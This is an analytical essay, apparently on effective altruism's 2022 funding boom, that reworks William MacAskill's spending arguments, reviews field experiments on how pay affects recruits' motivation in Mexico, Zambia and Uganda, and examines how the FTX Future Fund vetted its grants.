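If FTX had lost as much value as Coinbase, the donors were already giving away nearly all of their return. If FTX was worth nothing, as it was by November, they were giving away more than their return, so their wealth was shrinking. The table is rough, since some of the giving came from people's salaries, but it suggests that the case for a rapid increase in spending depended on one company's share price, which nobody could check because the shares did not trade.

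MacAskill had warned that cryptocurrency fortunes were volatile and that a crash at FTX could cut the total sharply. He still expected the total to grow. Before FTX, he had wondered whether Moskovitz and Tuna were a fluke, but a second fortune made it look more like a pattern. He knew of another person earning to give who was worth over a billion dollars and had no connection with FTX, and of several more on course to give hundreds of millions. Linch Zhang agreed with him and had bet another member, Joel Becker, that the movement would produce one more billionaire within nine or ten years, not counting cryptocurrency or inheritance.

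### What recruitment had earned

MacAskill thought that spending on community building had an extraordinary return. He estimated that the movement had spent something like $200 million on outreach and raised more than $30 billion, or about $150 for every dollar spent. He added in a footnote that anyone who doubted the movement could repeat a success like FTX should use a lower figure, though still one much higher than ten to one.

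The $30 billion is almost exactly what Bankman-Fried and Wang were worth. Without them, a ten-to-one return would require $2 billion from other donors recruited through outreach. That is plausible if the unnamed billionaire and the others on course to give hundreds of millions were all giving because of the movement, but MacAskill didn't show that they were.

The ratio is also an average over all past spending, while a funder deciding whether to expand needs to know what the next dollar will bring. Bankman-Fried heard the talk in 2012, when the movement's organisations were tiny, so they must have spent most of the $200 million after recruiting him. Some of the later money may have kept him committed or helped him find colleagues. Even so, the best return probably came from some of the earliest and cheapest work, and paying for many more retreats would not necessarily match that return.

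In the interview, MacAskill cited a more cautious estimate, apparently Benjamin Todd's, that movement building returned about 30% a year. At that rate, money grows about 14-fold in ten years, close to the figure in his footnote. Turning one dollar into 150 over the same period would take 65% a year. If 30% is right, recruitment was still a far better investment than the stock market, but the estimate also counted donations from people earning to give, so it may have relied on FTX too.

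A commenter called Finngoeslong objected that people who look for a good charity would have given to something anyway, so the movement could not take credit for all of their donations. Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member, replied that his own generosity would probably have faded with age if he had not lived among people who thought giving was normal. Todd calculated that if charities recommended by the movement are ten times as effective as the ones donors would have chosen, the movement is responsible for nine-tenths of the good done even by donors who would have given the same amount anyway. A return of ten to one would then fall to nine to one, or to five to one if the charities are only twice as effective. The objection therefore lowers the return but does not undermine it, unless the movement's recommendations were hardly better than other people's.

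Counting the $30 billion as a benefit raises a harder problem, because donors already found it difficult to spend the money they had, which was the reason for the essay. If an extra dollar does much less good than it used to, a return measured in dollars overstates the good that recruitment did. MacAskill would reply that outreach also recruited people who could spend the money, and that raising it was perhaps not even most of what outreach had achieved. That may be true, but the 150 to 1 return doesn't include the value of recruiting those people.

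He also left out the harm a business can do. A commenter called guyi argued that people can do more damage in making a fortune than they can make up for by giving it away, and cited Facebook's effects on politics and the emissions from cryptocurrency mining. Another commenter, Charles He, replied that dozens of exchanges already existed, so a new one probably added little to emissions. His point about emissions was fair, but a company can also harm its own customers, and nobody in that discussion considered what FTX might do to the people who kept their money there.

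### A pledge and a place at a retreat

MacAskill also thought that members had been too sceptical about their own prospects. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the movement, had once estimated that each person who promised to give away a tenth of their income was worth about $70,000 to good causes, and some members had called this too optimistic. MacAskill argued that if Bankman-Fried gave away everything he had and the other signatories gave nothing, each of the 7,000 pledges would still have been worth $2 million on average. (Bankman-Fried's $24 billion fortune divided by 7,000 is $3.4 million, so MacAskill may have discounted it.) That figure depends entirely on Bankman-Fried's donations.

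MacAskill argued that when a few rare successes account for most of the good, a movement's record so far will usually understate its true average, because those successes have probably not happened yet. Suppose each new member has a one in 20,000 chance of giving $20 billion, so that the average member is worth $1 million. A movement of 7,000 has a 70% chance of containing no such donor, and its record will then look poor. If it does contain one, its record will show $2.9 million per member, nearly three times the true average. MacAskill's argument applied to the years before FTX. By 2022 the movement's record included its one enormous success, so it was more likely to overstate the true average than understate it.

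The calculation about retreats needs much less to be true. MacAskill supposed that a place on an introductory retreat costs $200, and that a few of the people who attend might go on to earn and donate $100 million. The place pays for itself if

chance of producing such a donor × $100 million > $200

which means any chance better than one in 500,000. He thought the real chance was many times greater.

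Kaufman replied that $200 was very low, since housing alone would cost about that much before travel or the organisers' time. At $2,000 a place, the chance of gaining a $100 million donor has to be better than one in 50,000 per guest. It might well be, even without FTX. Suppose that one member in 7,500 eventually gives $100 million, and that one guest in ten joins because of the retreat. The chance is then one in 75,000, and a place is worth $1,333, which is more than MacAskill's $200 but less than $2,000. If five members in 7,500 give that much, a place is worth about $6,700, which is more than either price.

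So the conclusion that cheap retreats are worth running still holds after the loss of FTX, but it does not show that expensive ones are. MacAskill himself warned that organisers should pay less if they could get the same result for less, and that lavish spending could put people off. To justify spending a second $200 on the same guest, an organiser needs to think that the extra money raises the chance by another one in 500,000.

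MacAskill stated his broader claim, that funders should worry more about missed opportunities than wasted money, on the condition that "we put the risk of harm to one side". With harm included, the test becomes

(chance of a $100 million donor − chance of someone who does $100 million of damage) × $100 million > $200

The value of a retreat place depends heavily on the chance of recruiting a harmful person, because that chance is as small and as hard to estimate as the chance of recruiting a donor. If retreats are half as likely to recruit the harmful person as the donor, a place is worth half what it would be without that risk. If they are equally likely to recruit either, a place isn't worth funding at any price.

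### A hundred trial grants

Another of MacAskill's calculations supports giving out small grants without much research beforehand, to find out what works. In his example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, for $10 million in total. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but one finds a way to use $100 million that does 20% more good per dollar than the weakest project the funder would otherwise pay for. Spending the $100 million there does as much good as spending $120 million on projects like the weakest one, so the funder gains the equivalent of $20 million, twice what the grants cost.

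The same reasoning gives the lowest success rate at which such trials pay. A trial that costs *c* is worth making if

*p* × *S* × *e* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *S* is how much money the successful project can use, and *e* is how much better than the weakest project it is. With MacAskill's numbers, *p* has to be above $100,000 ÷ ($100 million × 0.2), or one in 200. The table gives the rate for other cases.

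| Good done per dollar, compared with the weakest funded project | Project can use $100 million | Project can use $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 120% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40 |
| 110% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 105% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |

At MacAskill's success rate of one in 100, only the top left corner has a comfortable margin. A funder whose best discovery could use only $20 million would lose money at that rate, and longtermist causes had few organisations near that size. A funder who makes 100 grants at that rate also has a 37% chance of finding nothing.

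The gain also depends on the funder staying rich. A donor who loses most of their money stops funding their weakest projects, which raises the standard a new project must meet. If the standard rises by more than 20%, MacAskill's discovery no longer meets it. Even if the discovery still qualifies, the funder has already spent $10 million on trials and no longer has $100 million to put into it.

He treated the 99 failures as harmless. If the average trial does as much damage as it costs, the funder needs a success rate of one in 100 to break even. That is the rate in his example, so the gain disappears. Woodside, who had warned that bad projects can do active harm, also thought people underestimated how quickly badly managed money could vanish, and mentioned Enron. A funder may also mistake a failure for a success. If it puts $100 million into a project half as good as the weakest one it normally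 funds, it loses the equivalent of $50 million, five times what all the trials cost.

Trial grants can still be a good idea, and MacAskill was surely right that it is often easier to judge a project after someone has tried it. The case for cheap trials is stronger in areas where a successful project could grow very large and a failed one would do little damage. It is weaker where results take decades to appear, as in much of AI safety, because the funder pays for the trial and still can't tell whether it worked.

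### Size against value for money

MacAskill argued that if money was plentiful, the movement should care less about finding the project that did the most good per dollar and more about projects that could grow. He told his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that an organisation half as cost-effective as another, but able to use ten times as much money, would do roughly five times as much good. Wiblin described this as moving from benefit divided by cost to benefit minus cost.

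MacAskill had earlier called such plans "megaprojects", but he came to prefer "massively scalable projects", partly because the old word already referred to dams and other public works that run far over budget. He wanted organisations to start small and be able to grow. His example was films and television about catastrophic risks, which can cost a lot and reach millions of people. In the comments, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested funding established academics, who spend much of their time applying for government grants that over 90% of applicants fail to get. He thought many would move their laboratories to the movement's problems if it offered them better odds.

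Joel McGuire objected that effective altruism would no longer be effective altruism if it stopped putting cost-effectiveness first. He hoped MacAskill meant only that a funder with more money should compare projects at the larger amount. Treating a painful but rare disease might be the best use of $10,000, but each new patient soon costs more to find, so cash transfers might be the better use of $10 million. The funder would sometimes choose different projects but would still be looking for the most good per dollar.

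An example shows how both men were partly right. Suppose a small project uses $1 million and does ten units of good per dollar, while a large one uses $10 million and does five. The large project does 50 million units of good and the small one does 10 million, so the large project's extra $9 million cost produces 40 million more units, or about 4.4 per dollar. A funder who could get more than 4.4 units per dollar elsewhere should choose the small project and spend the other $9 million there. Otherwise, the funder should choose the large one. MacAskill's advice was therefore right for a funder with more money than good ideas, but would become wrong if the money ran short.

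MacAskill gave the example of the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity with about three staff that had tested paint in Malawi, found dangerous levels of lead, and persuaded the government to enforce an existing rule. He expected an argument when he proposed that the Future Fund support it, since the fund gave to longtermist causes, but his colleagues agreed at once. He explained that donors had already funded the best work in AI safety, so it was much less clear what the next grant there would achieve. His explanation implies that the past success of AI safety grants was a poor guide to the value of a rapid increase in funding.

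### Reasons to wait

MacAskill was more sympathetic than most members to patient philanthropy, the view that donors should invest much of their money and give it away later. Longtermists call a period in which people have unusual influence over the long-run future a "hinge of history". In *Q and A with Will MacAskill*, he said that a donor deciding when to give should ask how influential this year is compared with the next decade or century, because knowing that the century as a whole is important is not enough. He did not think a hinge was dramatically more likely in the next ten years than between 2072 and 2082. He also thought people were learning more every year about how to do good, so a later donor would choose better.

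In an appendix to the essay, he gave his strongest reasons for not expanding quickly. The movement might do it badly and damage its culture in ways that would be hard to undo. Enormous sums might be extremely useful later, for instance to buy computing power shortly before someone built human-level AI, or to respond to a terrible pandemic. Extra money might also do so little good that trying to spend it would distract people from better work.

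MacAskill replied that even a patient donor should have been giving more. He argued that some good opportunities are open now, and that returns diminish if a donor spends everything in one period, so donors should spread their spending out. He cited a simple model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which a donor living at a moderately influential time should give away 2.4% of their money each year. If the present is about as influential as the next fifty years will be, but ten times as influential as the years after that, the figure is 0.83%. MacAskill warned readers not to rely on these numbers.

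Taken at face value, these figures support only part of his case. Of $40 billion, 2.4% is $960 million and 0.83% is about $330 million. Todd had estimated in 2021 that donors were giving away about 1% of their money a year, so the higher figure implied that they should give more. But the $1 billion that MacAskill expected the movement to give in 2022 was already 2.5%. A patient donor who accepted the model would have had no reason to increase giving to $2 billion.

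MacAskill thought that anyone who expected AI to transform the world within their lifetime should spend faster than the model advised, which is a strong reason for those who share that expectation. He also argued that building organisations now would let donors choose later whether to use them. That is true of a list of project ideas or a team of grantmakers, but less true of a charity with fifty employees, because closing it is expensive and disrupts people's lives.

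He also argued that donors should prepare especially for a future in which they had far more money, because they would do the most good then. They probably would do the most good in total, but each dollar does more when money is scarce, so wasting a million dollars does more harm in a poor future than in a rich one. A plan that suits only the rich future may therefore be a bad plan, even if that future matters more.

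One of his reasons was simply that it felt wrong to hold so much money while people were suffering. A commenter called Arepo thought that outsiders would feel the same, and that hoarding money could look as bad as spending it freely. This adds to Rosenfeld's argument about appearances, which considered only how the spending looked.

### What MacAskill conceded

MacAskill favoured ambition but still took the critics' worries seriously. He called a bad reputation one of the leading threats to the movement's existence. He believed most of the complaints came from avoidable mistakes, such as joking about money or choosing things that looked luxurious. One organisation received several complaints for holding a conference in a very grand building, although a charity owned it and the price was fairly low.

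MacAskill took his own donations more seriously as the movement grew richer. In the interview he estimated that he lost perhaps two days' worth of time by living on less, and he thought this was worthwhile to show that he was not in it for the money. Wiblin suggested that a person doing very important work might instead show more seriousness by buying whatever saved time. MacAskill answered that anyone would enjoy a convenient flight, whether or not they cared about doing good, so buying one gives other people no evidence of seriousness.

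He admitted that members might come to believe whatever donors believed. The Future Fund used regrantors partly so that applicants would have more than one person to persuade, and it was considering prizes for anyone who could change its mind on a major question. He also wanted the movement to praise organisations that closed when they should. No Lean Season, a charity that helped poor rural workers travel to cities for seasonal jobs, had shut down after a trial found smaller effects than it had hoped, and had published its reasons.

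He conceded that a project meant to do good can do almost unlimited harm, whereas a company that fails can lose only what it has. He thought the movement was managing this risk well because the main funders consulted one another, and he feared that members' objections would block good projects more often than bad ones got through. Of his concessions, this one is the hardest to reconcile with his calculations, because anyone who believes the possible harm is almost unlimited has to include it in a calculation about rare and extreme outcomes.

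### The same argument in 2026

Four years later, a writer on the Forum made a similar case about a new set of donors. Citing an essay by Nan Ransohoff, the writer predicted that the OpenAI foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic would soon give away about $50 billion a year. That is 25 times the annual sum MacAskill had thought it would be a huge challenge to spend, and a hundred times what GiveWell directs. The writer wanted people to start charities, organisations that help others start charities, and new grantmaking groups before the money arrived.

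Like Todd in 2021, the writer thought the shortage was of people. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving had written that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

Unlike MacAskill's essay, the post advised against earning to give, and its writer had also changed their mind about saving money to donate later. If much more money is coming, the best projects will soon have all they need, so a gift does more good now. Suppose a dollar buys three units of good today and will buy two once the new donors arrive. An investor earning 5% a year would need more than eight years to make up the difference. This is a good argument for a small donor who is sure that the money is coming. If it never comes, the donor has given up the investment return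 but has still funded good projects.

People who start organisations take a bigger risk, because they depend on money that others have not yet given. One commenter doubted that much of it would appear, since billionaires often promise large donations and seldom follow through. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and another commenter pointed out that Daniela Amodei had recently repeated the pledge in an interview. The first commenter was still doubtful, and offered an even bet that her brother Dario, the company's chief executive, would give away less than $1 billion by June 2027.

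The same critic also thought the post had the order wrong, because a new charity needs money before it can learn to use more of it. Others saw no sign that funding was abundant. One had spoken to about half a dozen founders of global health and wellbeing charities, who were either looking for income from sources other than donors or expecting to close if their next funding application failed. Another called funding for nuclear security work dire.

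## Does money draw in less committed people or bend judgement?

MacAskill and his critics both relied on claims about how people respond to money. CitizenTen expected generous funding to attract people who cared less, while Ben West's experience of hiring suggested that modest pay put off able people who cared a lot. Economists have tested versions of both claims in field experiments, in which an employer recruits for real jobs and offers different terms in randomly chosen places. Three of these experiments recruited for public service jobs in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda, and their results were mixed.

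### A higher salary in Mexico

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studies a 2011 drive by the Mexican government to recruit 350 agents, who would find out which public services people lacked in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The government advertised the job in 106 localities. It told applicants in 65 of them, chosen at random, that the job paid 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500), and told applicants in the other 41 that it paid 3,750 pesos. In all, 2,254 people took a three-hour exam that tested their reasoning and asked about their personality and motives.

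The higher salary attracted people of higher ability. They solved 9.0 of 12 reasoning puzzles on average, compared with 8.5 in the low-salary localities, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. They had also earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. The government then made offers to randomly chosen applicants who had passed the reasoning test. About 43% accepted at the lower salary and 58% at the higher one, mostly because staff could more easily reach candidates offered the higher salary when they phoned some weeks later.

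The results on motivation were mixed. Applicants in the high-salary localities scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service, covering compassion, social justice and self-sacrifice. But the share who had done charity work in the past year was nearly ten percentage points lower than in the low-salary localities, where it was 60.5%. Volunteering and integrity test scores hardly differed. Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that higher pay had not attracted less motivated applicants. The questionnaire results support that conclusion, but charity work is closer to the evidence that Thomas Woodside wanted funders to use, because people had done it before they knew about the money.

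In their model, higher pay can either raise or lower applicants' motivation. Roughly, people apply if the salary plus the value they place on serving the public is more than they could earn elsewhere. Someone who could earn 5,000 pesos a month elsewhere will apply for a job at 3,750 only if public service is worth more than 1,250 pesos a month to them. At 5,000, the same person will apply even if they care very little about public service. If earning power is unrelated to motivation, a higher salary lowers the average applicant's motivation. If people who can earn more also care enough more about public service, a higher salary raises both average ability and average motivation, because the low salary had been keeping out able people who cared.

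The effect of money on the average newcomer depends on whether people with the best alternatives care more or less than others about doing good. Rosenfeld and Hubinger disagreed about spending partly because nobody knew which was true of the students the movement hoped to recruit.

### Careers in Zambia

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, studied a similar worry in Zambia. In 2010 the government created a civil service post for rural health workers, to replace informal workers who had often volunteered for churches and charities. Officials hoped a civil service career would attract skilled people but feared it would attract people with little interest in their communities.

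The researchers randomly divided 48 districts into two groups. Posters in one group emphasised helping the community, and those in the other emphasised the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer. Neither poster mentioned pay, because the government had not yet set it. Everyone hired then learned about the same career prospects and trained together for a year. Since they all now had the same rewards to work for, any later difference in their work should have come mainly from who had applied.

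The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results and more ambition. On average these applicants were less prosocial, meaning less attached to their community and its interests, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance and appeared only among the weaker candidates. The strongest candidates were equally prosocial in both groups, as Ashraf and colleagues had predicted. People with excellent exam results usually have other options, so those who apply to be village health workers probably care about the work.

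Local panels interviewed about five people per post and gave the most weight to skill. The people they chose had the same average prosociality in both groups, 2.55 on the researchers' scale. Picking at random from the same applicants would typically have given 2.46 in the career districts and 2.54 in the others, so the panels' choices removed a small gap.

The 307 new workers started in August 2012. Over the next 18 months, those recruited with the community posters made an average of 319 household visits each, and those recruited with the career posters made 94 more (29%). The share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas the career recruits served. The workers reported their own visits by text message, so Ashraf and colleagues checked the reports against clinic records and a household survey. They found no sign that the career recruits were exaggerating.

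Measurable differences, such as exam scores, explained only 44% of the gap in visits. Advertising a career had therefore attracted people who were better in ways an interviewer could not easily have seen. This supports Ryan Carey's point that a movement known for thrift may never meet some of the people it fails to attract.

### Advertised earnings in Uganda

The Ugandan experiment gave the opposite result. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) worked with BRAC, a large charity that was recruiting women as part-time health promoters in villages where it had never operated. The promoters would visit households, give advice, check on pregnant women, and sell soap, salt and cooking oil. Their only pay was the profit on those sales. Existing promoters earned 7,000 to 200,000 shillings a month, and 30,000 on average.

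Each village saw a leaflet with only one of these three figures. All were true, and the job was the same everywhere, so the leaflets changed only what women expected to earn. In a separate group of villages, Deserranno asked women what they thought the job was for. Among those who had seen the lowest figure, 40% thought promoters did it mainly to earn money, compared with 47% of those who had seen the highest.

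The main experiment covered 315 villages and 4,863 potential applicants. Deserranno found that the high figure attracted 36% more applicants but changed the kind of women who applied. An earlier version of the study, in Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), gives more detail, though its figures may differ slightly from the published ones. Women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure instead of the lowest, while women who had never done so were three times as likely to apply. BRAC hired 301 women, and when Deserranno gave them a private chance to donate to a health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest.

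Recruits who had seen the highest earnings figure were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years, a 72% increase, according to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. This implies that about 19% of recruits shown the low figure quit, compared with about 33% of those shown the highest.

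Disappointment probably explains part of the gap, since most women who read about earning 200,000 shillings made far less. When Deserranno compared recruits with similar levels of prosocial motivation, the gap shrank by 40%, and what remained might have been due to chance. The published results still show that the more prosocial recruits stayed longer and did more. BRAC has since changed its recruitment, and its staff now emphasise the voluntary side of the job and say less about earnings.

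### Why the results differ

Deserranno argued that people use pay to guess what an unfamiliar job is like. The Mexican and Zambian jobs were salaried government posts, and applicants knew the government as an employer. In the Ugandan villages nobody knew BRAC, and the job combined health care with selling groceries. A woman who read that she could earn 200,000 shillings might reasonably conclude that the job was mainly sales and would not suit someone who wanted to help her neighbours.

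This is probably right about Uganda, but the Zambian post was new too, and the posters there also changed what people thought the job offered. When recruits arrived for training, Ashraf and colleagues gave each one 50 beans to divide among cards naming possible benefits of the job. Those who had seen the career posters put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others, and less on serving the community. Zambia may have avoided Uganda's problem partly because its panels had more people to choose from.

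| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Federal government | Government | Charity new to the villages |
| More attractive offer | Salary a third higher | Career prospects | Highest earnings figure |
| Candidates per post | About 6 | About 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Effect on applicants' motivation | Mixed | Lower among weaker candidates | Lower |
| Effect on those hired | Not measured | 29% more visits | More resignations |

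The Ugandan recruiters had two or three applicants for each village, so when community-minded women stayed away, there was often nobody similar to hire. The offer also did not attract more educated women to make up for the loss of motivation. Deserranno suggested this was because women in these villages had similar levels of schooling and income.

Other studies of such schemes had varied results. A Danish experiment that Deserranno cited found that higher public-sector wages would attract candidates who were more dishonest and less interested in public service, whereas the Mexican integrity tests showed no such effect. In another Ugandan study, *When financial incentives backfire* (2020), researchers randomly assigned health workers already in the job either to sell a treatment for childhood diarrhoea door to door and keep the profit, or to deliver it free. The sellers visited fewer households,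 although they had more to gain from each visit. Yet according to the slides of *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, financial incentives and community monitoring did matter for another group of frontline workers, while recruitment made little difference.

### Students and researchers

A first-year student deciding whether to run an effective altruism group is in a similar position to the Ugandan women. She may never have heard of the organisations involved, and the role combines a moral purpose with travel, dinners and pay. If she first hears that someone will fly her to a conference, she may conclude that the group is for people who like free trips. A student who wants to help others may leave for that reason.

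Rosenfeld had suggested that organisers explain why a project matters before they mention that someone will pay for it. The Ugandan experiment is the best evidence for that advice, because the leaflets changed who applied without changing the job. But organisers who follow it will still have to mention money eventually. In Zambia, recruits who had seen the community posters learned about careers only during their training. This led them to put 27% more weight on career prospects and 15% less on serving the community by the end of the experiment, but they were no more likely than the others to leave.

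Experienced researchers applying to an established AI safety organisation look more like the strong candidates in Zambia. Many could earn more at a technology company, so applying is some evidence that they care. The strength of that evidence depends on what each applicant could earn elsewhere. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a laboratory pays $150,000. An engineer who could earn $300,000 at another employer gives up half of that to work there, so applying is a costly signal of commitment, as frugality used to be. A postdoctoral researcher on $60,000 more than doubles their pay, so their application is not such a signal.

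On this view, a funder checking whether money attracts uncommitted people should compare each offer with what the person could get elsewhere. The most generous offers of 2022 look worst by that test. A 16-year-old who wins a $50,000 scholarship gives up nothing comparable, and a student paid to organise a group usually has no better-paid alternative on campus. None of these experiments included offers that large relative to what people already had, and the two Mexican salaries differed by only a third.

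The same comparison helps with a disagreement under Rosenfeld's post. One commenter was sad that community building had become comfortable and prestigious. Many earlier organisers had accepted lower pay or worse career prospects, so the commenter now trusted the typical new organiser much less. Manuel Allgaier, who directed EA Germany, replied that the work was hard, paid less than he and his peers could earn elsewhere, and had less status than research. Both could be right, since pay can rise a great deal and still be below what people could earn in other jobs. If Allgaier's situation was typical of full-time organisers, they were still giving something up.

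### Work that nobody can count

Ashraf and colleagues could measure success by counting household visits and weighing children. The Zambian selection panels could also compare applicants' exam results, and much of the gain depended on their choosing the best candidates. Funders of student groups and AI safety research had no comparable exam and often no agreed measure of success. If they rank applicants poorly, the people they fund will be closer to the average applicant, who in Zambia was more skilled but perhaps slightly less prosocial.

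That might not matter much. Choosing applicants at random in Zambia would have lowered prosociality by about 0.08 points, around a tenth of a standard deviation. It would have mattered more in Uganda, where the less prosocial women were no better educated.

The Ugandan results also suggest that motivation matters more when supervisors cannot see the work. BRAC's supervisors visited promoters every week and set targets for how many households each promoter visited, but they could less easily check the quality of those visits. Deserranno found that women recruited with the lowest earnings figure more often visited households with young children or a pregnant woman, which take longer. A promoter trying to reach her target with little effort would have avoided them. The low-figure recruits also did no worse than the others on the health information they gave, another measure of quality.

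Most of the value of AI safety research lies in that kind of quality. A researcher can produce papers on convenient problems, just as a promoter could meet her target with easy visits, and an organiser can fill a group with Bobs. The Zambian experiment shows that career rewards can attract better workers, but it is weaker evidence for research and organising than for health visits. The Ugandan warning about motivation probably applies more strongly to research and organising.

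None of the experiments tested CitizenTen's greatest fear, that people would learn to fake commitment. The Mexican applicants did not know whether the government would use their answers about public service, and the Ugandan recruits donated in private after BRAC had hired them. Applicants to effective altruist funders know that sounding committed may help, so their answers are probably less reliable than the ones in these studies.

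### What a survey of members would need to ask

The surveys that members cited during the debate did not test whether the new money attracted less committed people. They covered topics such as discomfort at a retreat, opinions about the money, and satisfaction with the movement. A survey could test the effect on commitment by comparing people who joined before the money arrived with those who joined after, but the result could depend on the questions. In Mexico, a survey with questions only about attitudes would have shown that higher pay attracted slightly more public-spirited people, while one with questions only about recent charity work would have shown the reverse.

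Donations are a better test of commitment than opinions, but a simple comparison would mislead because people who joined in 2022 were often students, who have little to give at first. A fair survey would compare them with other members at the same age and income. It would also need to find people who had left, since otherwise the 2022 group might look more committed than it was.

### Whether pay changes what people believe

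Rosenfeld's worry about judgement is harder to test than the worry about who joins, because the student he describes is sincere when she arrives. He relied on psychology research. In one study, financial incentives significantly altered people's moral judgements. In another, people held evidence for their existing views to a lower standard than evidence against them. He also cited research suggesting that people think less clearly when a lot of money is at stake.

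He did not say how large these effects were or whether other researchers had repeated the experiments, so his evidence makes the claim plausible but doesn't show how much it matters. The finding about evidence also applies to people who receive no money. A member who has given away a tenth of their income for years, and defended the idea to sceptical friends, has a strong motive to believe it was worthwhile. Frugality may have kept out people who wanted an easy life, but it would not have made those who joined impartial. Only the study of incentives bears directly on whether payment adds to the bias.

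Economists' experiments provide limited evidence. The Zambian recruits had applied to serve their communities, but those who learned about careers during training came to describe the benefits of their job differently. This shows that new information about rewards can change how sincere people see their work, but not that it makes them less able to notice when the work is failing, as Rosenfeld feared.

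Banerjee's conversion at a retreat suggests that money can also affect beliefs indirectly, by paying for newcomers to spend time among people who already agree with one another. A funder could avoid some of this influence without cutting stipends, by inviting informed critics and leaving people time to read.

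## Could funders check what they were paying for?

Opportunists and biased recruits do less damage if funders notice when a grant is going badly and stop paying. In 2022, many people doubted that funders had time to do this. Their doubts centred on the Future Fund, which launched with a team of four: Beckstead, MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, or roughly $33 million per team member in four months.

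### What the Future Fund checked

Beckstead knew that some people imagined the fund's procedure as "YOLO #sendit". In his May clarifications he listed the steps in a typical grant. A staff member or regrantor recommended it, and a staff member screened it for warning signs. Experts reviewed it if it was technical, another staff member endorsed it, and someone gave an independent final sign-off. The fund also consulted over a dozen outside advisers, and Open Philanthropy's staff helped a great deal. But on a team of four, whoever gave the independent sign-off was probably a close colleague of whoever had proposed the grant.

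The open call had two people read each of its 1,700 applications, so it needed 3,400 reviews, and the fund decided most cases within about two weeks. If the four team members had done all the reviews in ten working days, each would have read 85 applications a day. If a dozen advisers had shared the work equally with them, each person would have read about 21 a day. Even at 85 a day, a reviewer can reject proposals that have little to do with a fund's aims, and Beckstead and colleagues judged that a large majority were of this kind. They took longer over about 12% of applications and spent a lot of their time debating borderline ones.

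Almost none of the rejected applicants learned why. Bankman-Fried said it was impossible to give constructive feedback on thousands of applications. Ferenc Huszár, a commenter, doubted that a fund that couldn't explain its decisions could be making them well. Beckstead answered that larger grants often took more than two weeks and that giving feedback would take staff away from other work. He also expected a few angry applicants to use badly worded feedback against the fund on Twitter or in threats of lawsuits.

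Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill, said he would rather have a 20% chance of a grant without feedback than a 10% chance with it. But a commenter called Khorton had only asked for ready-made categories of reasons. Another commenter had worked at TripleByte, a recruitment company whose interviewers ticked boxes to add prewritten advice to each rejection, and estimated that this took 30 seconds per candidate. At that rate, the open call's roughly 1,630 rejections would take about 14 hours. Huszár had not shown that the decisions were bad, since a fund can choose well without writing down its reasons, but applicants who never hear the reasons can't point out mistakes in them.

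Beckstead also told a reader that staff made rough calculations of a grant's value in only a minority of cases, usually when they disagreed about a large grant or a new area. Otherwise they considered how concrete the plans were, whether the applicant was working on a key problem, and how quickly the budget could sensibly grow. By July the fund was working on a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness. Most of the grants it had made by then probably had no written estimate of what they would achieve.

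Regrantors worked even faster. *The Future Fund's regranting program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead 2022) announced an initial group of 21, and by April there were more than 100. The fund usually approved their grants within 72 hours. One approval within 24 hours allowed a law student named Braden Leach to choose biosecurity policy over a job at a law firm. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were, judging quality partly by whether it later funded the same projects itself. Regrantors could therefore earn more by granting more and by guessing which projects the staff would like. But over half had made no grants by mid-June, so the payments had not driven everyone to spend.

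The fund kept its regrantors' names private. When a reader asked for a list, Ryan Carey replied that publishing one would make the system easy to manipulate. A commenter called Gavin imagined an applicant reading a regrantor's whole blog to write the perfect proposal. He accepted that secrecy also carried risks, including favouritism and too little accountability, but thought they were smaller than the risk of manipulation.

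Staff checked regrants for conflicts of interest, which are hard to avoid in a small movement. The fund's own largest grants raised the same problem. Its staff-initiated grants included about $14 million to CEA, which MacAskill had helped to found. Beckstead and colleagues published the grant but did not say whether MacAskill took part in the decision.

The CEA grant also complicates one of Beckstead's reassurances. In May he wrote that the fund had "not actually done much community-building funding" and that other donors paid for most of the spending people complained about. By the end of June the fund had put $34 million into effective altruism itself, more than into any other area. Both statements can be true if the large grants came late, but people he had reassured in May had reason to reconsider in July.

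### The two curses

Rosenfeld had applied to bad publicity the unilateralist's curse, under which the most optimistic funder decides. MacAskill also warned of the opposite failure, in which everyone has a veto and so the most pessimistic person decides. He called this the bureaucrat's curse and credited it to Beckstead.

The table shows how often a project would go ahead under different rules if five funders each misjudged 30% of the projects they saw and made their mistakes independently.

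| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can pay | 83% | Over 99% |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 17% |
| A majority must agree | 16% | 84% |

MacAskill advised following the median view, which for a yes-or-no decision among five funders means the majority. If harmful and good projects are equally common, this is the best of the three rules as long as a harmful project does between about a quarter and four times as much damage as a good one does good. If the possible damage is greater, a veto is better. MacAskill had conceded that the damage can be almost unlimited, so a veto is sometimes right, for example over research that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

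The majority rule also depends on funders making different mistakes. The two largest longtermist funders consulted each other closely and had very similar worldviews. If all five funders in the example made the same mistakes, a majority would let through 30% of harmful projects instead of 16%, and a funder would learn nothing by asking the others.

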